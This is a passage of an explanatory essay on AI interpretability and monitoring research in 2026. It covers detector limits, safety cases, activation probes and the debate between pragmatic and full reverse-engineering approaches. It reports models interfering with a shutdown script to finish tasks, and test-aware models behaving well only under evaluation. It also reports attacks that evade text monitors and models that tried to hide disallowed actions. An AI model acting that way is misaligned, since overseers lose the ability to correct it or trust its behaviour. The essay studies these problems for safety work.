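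The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 300 trials consist of 30 situations with ten near-copies of each, they may provide only as much evidence as 30 independent trials, and the bound for a perfect detector rises to 9.5%. If the fault needs a trigger that never occurs in testing, as with the model that used a memory file, silent trials provide no evidence about it, however many are run.

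The share of faults a detector catches also depends on the kind of fault. According to Anthropic, one of the monitors it used for Mythos Preview, which reads text, caught 97% of the attempts in one set of covert tasks but about 0% of attacks that used the best strategy found by a tester from METR, an independent evaluation organisation. A detector that reads activations has the same difficulty, since researchers can measure its misses only on faults they already know about.

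Anthropic offers a reason to expect that monitoring would eventually produce evidence. Suppose a model attacks with the same small probability at each of many opportunities, independently. Whatever that probability is, the chance of exactly one attack is at most about 37%. So the model will probably either never attack or attack at least twice, and a second attack would give the monitors another chance to catch it.

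This is correct, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because it includes the cases with no attack. At the probability that makes a single attack most likely, the chances of no attack, one attack, and two or more are about 37%, 37% and 26%. If the model attacks at all, it does so more than once only about 42% of the time (26/63). Anthropic adds that a model is unlikely to tune its rate of attack so precisely, but a model that attacked more rarely would be even less likely to attack twice.

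### Safety cases and risk reports

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Internal evidence could support one step of such an argument, for example that a model's good behaviour is not merely a result of recognising tests. The rest of the argument would still have to cover what happens if that step is wrong.

Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview similarly argues first that the model is unlikely to attempt seriously harmful actions, and then that monitoring and security would probably stop it if it tried. It concludes that the risk is very low, but higher than for previous models.

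Internal evidence has a small role in this argument. Anthropic says it is "further reassured" by a limited amount of work on the internals of recent models. To address evaluation awareness, it mainly monitors how the model behaves when employees use it for real work, because this isn't a test. It relies on steering mostly for extreme situations that rarely arise in employees' work, and it did not use steering in its most realistic audits. This seems a reasonable weight to give the evidence, because most of the argument would still hold if the steering results turned out to be misleading.

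### Activation probes in use

Probes already help to monitor commercial models, but for a narrower purpose. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), a team at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect users who want help with cyberattacks. Existing designs performed poorly when the team moved from short conversations to long ones, so the team developed new designs. Combining a probe with a language model that checks some cases gave the best balance of accuracy and compute. This work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

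These probes detect misuse by the user, and people can easily write harmful and harmless requests to use as training examples. Training a probe to detect a model's own deceptive intentions is much harder. If a researcher tells a model to lie, the model is following instructions, so its activations may differ from those of a model that deceives for its own reasons.

Banks have a strong interest in such methods because regulators expect them to understand and monitor the models they use. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), Tatsat and Shater, researchers at Barclays, demonstrated mechanistic interpretability on financial tasks, including trading strategies, sentiment analysis, and the detection of bias and hallucinations. They say they know of no earlier application of this kind in finance. Their work shows what a bank could monitor, but the bank would still need to measure misses and false alarms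 on its own cases, as with any other detector.

The need for internal monitors may grow. Companies commonly monitor a model by having another model read its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

### Amodei's goal and Nanda's argument

In the April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. The following month, Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that current methods make errors and leave part of the network unexplained, so a failure to find deception doesn't rule it out. More capable models might also be harder to interpret. Nanda did not think behavioural tests would be reliable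 either, since a deceptive model could behave well during them. The essay recommended using interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

As of December 2026, Amodei's deadline has not quite passed, but the goal still looks distant. Researchers can now find some problems that a model's text does not reveal, such as unspoken awareness of tests and graders, and they have used internal evidence in audits of commercial models. They cannot yet do this reliably. Anthropic's audits missed the severity of the problems in Mythos 5, and its investigators later treated the internal evidence as only suggestive. It is also unclear how anyone could tell whether a method finds "most" problems, because a full list of faults exists only for games in which they were planted.

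Nanda's argument has held up well so far. None of the 2026 audits and investigations shows that internal methods can rule out deception, and Anthropic's risk report uses these methods largely as Nanda recommended, as a supplement to other safeguards.

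## Is a complete understanding of a model still the aim?

Complete understanding is no longer the main aim of the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, although some researchers, notably at OpenAI, still argue for it. Anthropic's long-term plan had been to break whole networks into parts that people can interpret, and to describe how those parts interact to produce behaviour. When Olah (2023) set out the hopes behind this work in *Interpretability Dreams*, the team was focusing on superposition and had left scaling to large models for later.

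Nanda, who runs DeepMind's team, once had similar hopes. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin (2025), Nanda said the most ambitious version was probably dead, because the obstacles were too great to overcome before competition pushed companies to deploy human-level AI. Nanda had moved from expecting a low chance of an enormous benefit to expecting a high chance of a medium one.

### DeepMind's case for concrete problems

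In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems directly relevant to the safety of very capable AI. They measure progress with proxy tasks, objective tests that stand in for a goal nobody can measure yet. They consider a proxy task good if success on it would convince them that they had come closer to the goal.

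Their best argument comes from their own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which took up much of 2024. They compared SAE designs by reconstruction error and sparsity, and the scores improved. But nobody could say whether a smaller error meant that SAEs made activations more readable, which was what they cared about. They learned far more from practical tests such as detecting harmful prompts, where SAEs did worse than they had predicted.

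They also give an example of what partial understanding can achieve. Anthropic's researchers did not need to know how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test in order to suppress its awareness of being tested. When they suppressed it, the model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

The team tries the simplest method first, and sometimes that is enough, without any need to examine activations. Some models had interfered with a script that was about to shut them down partway through a set of mathematics problems, which looked like self-preservation. Nanda told Wiblin that a colleague read the models' written reasoning and found that they seemed to be interfering because a shutdown would stop them from completing the task. When the team told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the interference stopped. It also stopped when the team said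 it would delete the model and replace it with a better one, as long as the team asked the model in the prompt to let this happen.

This approach suits questions about a particular incident. The team wants enough evidence to explain why a model did something, and does not try to prove that the model would never do anything harmful. The team also doesn't claim that ambitious work is useless or should stop.

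### Anthropic's reasons for changing course

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The team now gives more weight to research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The other reason is that models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, so Anthropic needs to find the causes and explain them to the public.

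Both reasons concern what Anthropic needs soon, and neither implies that full understanding is impossible. The new methods are also far from finished. Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the update, reports that Anthropic does not consider activation monitoring reliable enough to be a main line of defence, but thinks it can catch problems that text monitors would miss.

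The team still pursues part of its older agenda, the basic science of how models think and generalise from their training, but it now studies cognition at several levels of abstraction. For example, the Jacobian lens shows which concepts a model has available without tracing the circuits that produced them.

Sentences are a still coarser level of analysis. A circuit describes one forward pass, whereas a reasoning model may run thousands of passes before it answers, with a random choice of token after each. DeepMind's researchers have therefore supported work that treats each sentence of the reasoning as a step. To measure how much a sentence matters, researchers let the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it, and compare how often the answer is right. If 40 of the first set are right and 85 of the second, the sentence raised the chance of success by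 45 percentage points. This method does not explain how the model produced the sentence, but it can help researchers choose which of the thousands of forward passes to examine more closely.

### The case for full reverse engineering

Gao (2025) argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that work on complete understanding should continue. Gao, who works at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, where each experiment gives a little information that may be misleading. Complete understanding would be more like using a debugger, which can show at once that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. It would matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is honest or that it is behaving well only until it has a chance to pursue other aims.

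Gao's other reason is that future AI will probably be very different from today's. If developers know why a safety method works, they have some idea of whether it will keep working. Without that knowledge, they may get no warning before it fails. A commenter on the essay adds that pragmatic methods mostly find a signal and then optimise against it, which gives the model an incentive to hide it. Developers who understood the cause of a fault could correct that instead.

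Attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge illustrate Gao's point. In the interview, Nanda compares a model's factual memory to a database in which an edit may leave the old record in place and add ten new ones that drown it out. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome can answer "Rome" when someone mentions the tower and asks where Barack Obama was born. Shone and Dunlap looked for something similar in public models that others had trained to forget material about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The model scores low on a test of its answers either way, but the difference matters a great deal if anyone can download the model and try to undo the training.

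### Do proxy tasks reward understanding?

Critics of the pragmatic programme make the related complaint that its researchers judge work on a model's internals against simple methods that skip the extra work of studying them. Projects then survive only if they beat those methods, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. If a project revealed a lot about a model but steered it less well than a prompt does, it would look like a failure.

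The complaint seems right about the incentives. But in the forgetting example, a better proxy task, such as trying to recover the forgotten facts, could have exposed the problem. And when an elaborate method loses to a simple one, researchers learn something they might otherwise have avoided finding out. The harder problem is that someone has to think of the better task, and they may need to understand the mechanism first.

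Gao agrees that researchers need ways to measure progress, and proposes two for ambitious work. One replaces a feature's activations with values predicted from its written explanation, and checks whether the model still performs well. The other, causal scrubbing, swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. At the end of 2025, every existing method scored zero on the strictest versions of such tests. Tigges and colleagues have since run a test of the first kind on individual neurons, with partial success.

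Circuits have also become simpler. The indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads, with 1,664 channels in total. In the sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. Gao and colleagues also used a somewhat stricter test. Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside their circuit with averages over sentences of the same form, which still contain whatever those sentences have in common. Gao and colleagues used averages over the whole training text, so the circuit had to supply more of the information itself.

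These circuits come from small models built to be readable, and Gao acknowledges that randomly chosen parts of the same models are much harder to interpret. The hope is that researchers would learn enough from a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, to build an interpretable GPT-2, and so on.

One commenter doubts that complete understanding makes sense as a goal. The world is very detailed, a capable model absorbs much of that detail, and no person can hold all of it. It doesn't help much to require only that a person could answer any particular question given enough time. To be certain of the answer, they would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If strong evidence is enough, the commenter sees little difference between this goal and pragmatic work. Backup heads make even strong evidence hard to get. Gao concedes that full understanding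 might not be possible but argues that the potential benefit justifies the attempt.

### Can anyone plan a discovery?

Another argument for open-ended work is that people rarely find important theories by working backwards from an application. Newton probably could not have said in advance what mechanics would be used for, and he might have abandoned it if asked to show results within ten years.

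Interpretability research has already had some practical benefits. Potts writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the discovery of induction heads, which came from reverse engineering tiny transformers, later led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer. Potts also mentions that Zeiler and Fergus used their method for looking inside image models to find a record-setting classifier in 2013. These benefits mostly made models more capable, but the argument for ambitious interpretability is about making them safer.

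The historical argument also has a selection problem, since people remember the open-ended projects that succeeded. Most progress probably comes from small improvements. Researchers in DeepMind's programme can still follow their curiosity, but are asked to start from a setting that is likely to be useful and to check regularly that they are making progress. Nobody knows whether that is enough freedom for a discovery on the scale of Newton's.

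### The case for starting from the top

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object to the whole bottom-up approach in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They regard a large network as a complex system, like a brain or the weather. People understand such systems mainly through large-scale patterns; meteorologists, for example, do not follow individual molecules. An explanation short enough for a person to grasp would probably lose much of what matters, because it would have to compress an enormous number of weights. They also point to methods, including saliency maps and SAEs, that attracted great interest and then disappointed.

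Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which starts from patterns of activity across many neurons that are associated with a concept such as honesty, and reads or changes those patterns directly. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 is similar, as is much of Anthropic's current interpretability work.

Top-down methods have their own weakness, though, because researchers usually have to decide which concept to look for. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" by tracing a computation from its parts, and nobody would have thought to search for it. The argument from compression is also stronger against a complete account of a model than against an account of one behaviour, which may be fairly short. If most neurons turn out to be readable, as Cammarata contends, that would help researchers understand a model's parts, but it would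 not answer the compression argument against a complete account.

### What changes if AI agents do the research?

How practical it is to understand a model fully depends partly on whether people or software do the work. Patel and colleagues paid 5 to 60 cents for each automatically annotated attribution graph, so a million graphs would cost $50,000 to $600,000 at that rate. Annotating them by hand would take one to two million hours, or roughly 500 to 1,000 working years. Labelling the parts of a large model is therefore now feasible, but the labels can be too coarse, and a million labelled graphs would still not explain the model as a whole.

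Agents seem able to do more than label. Sina reports that Anthropic's AI agents have made early progress in locating components involved in misaligned behaviour. An AI agent also played the auditor in the game run by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, and it sometimes found the planted fault.

The most impressive result from 2026 concerns training, not interpretability. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten kinds of fault, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and tried to improve the model's scores on public benchmarks. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. The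 improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not trained for and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents with human ideas did not help.

Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because a benchmark decides whether a fix works. When the only check is a person's judgement, an automated researcher's mistakes may go unnoticed. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) likewise describes success in alignment research as enormously hard to measure, unlike particular failures. How well a network has been explained is easier to measure than the former but harder than the latter. Agents could work to improve scores on Gao's measures, much as they did on safety benchmarks, but they might then find false explanations that score well, just as SAEs trained on random networks can get good scores for their descriptions. Using automated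 researchers therefore makes it more important to have tests that false explanations are unlikely to pass.

It is also unclear who would have this understanding. The *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, gives the example of a family doctor who uses an AI system to help with a diagnosis, and considers letting users question and edit models in ordinary language. The doctor would get answers to particular questions rather than a full explanation of the model, which may be all most people need. But if another AI system supplies the answers, the doctor has to trust that system, and the agenda warns that explanations written by models are unreliable without mechanistic checks.

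### Facts and priorities

Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as whether the simple circuits found in small sparse models have counterparts in ordinary large ones, and whether explanations short enough for people to use predict what a large model does in new situations. Another is whether agents can check such explanations in addition to producing them. How soon AI will become dangerous is also a factual question, though nobody can answer it by studying a network. Whether a ten-year programme is worth starting depends largely on the answer.

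Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose full reverse engineering has a 3% chance of producing a benefit worth 100, and pragmatic work has a 60% chance of producing one worth 4. The expected benefits are 3 and 2.4, so someone who cares only about the average would choose reverse engineering. Someone who wants to be fairly sure of achieving something would choose pragmatic work. (The numbers are invented, and changing the 3% to 2% would reverse the first choice.)

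The two sides agree more than their essays suggest. Nanda and Lindsey both commented on a draft of Gao's essay, and the commenter who thinks full understanding is unattainable still wants most of the ambitious projects to continue. The two sides mainly disagree about how many people should work on these projects.
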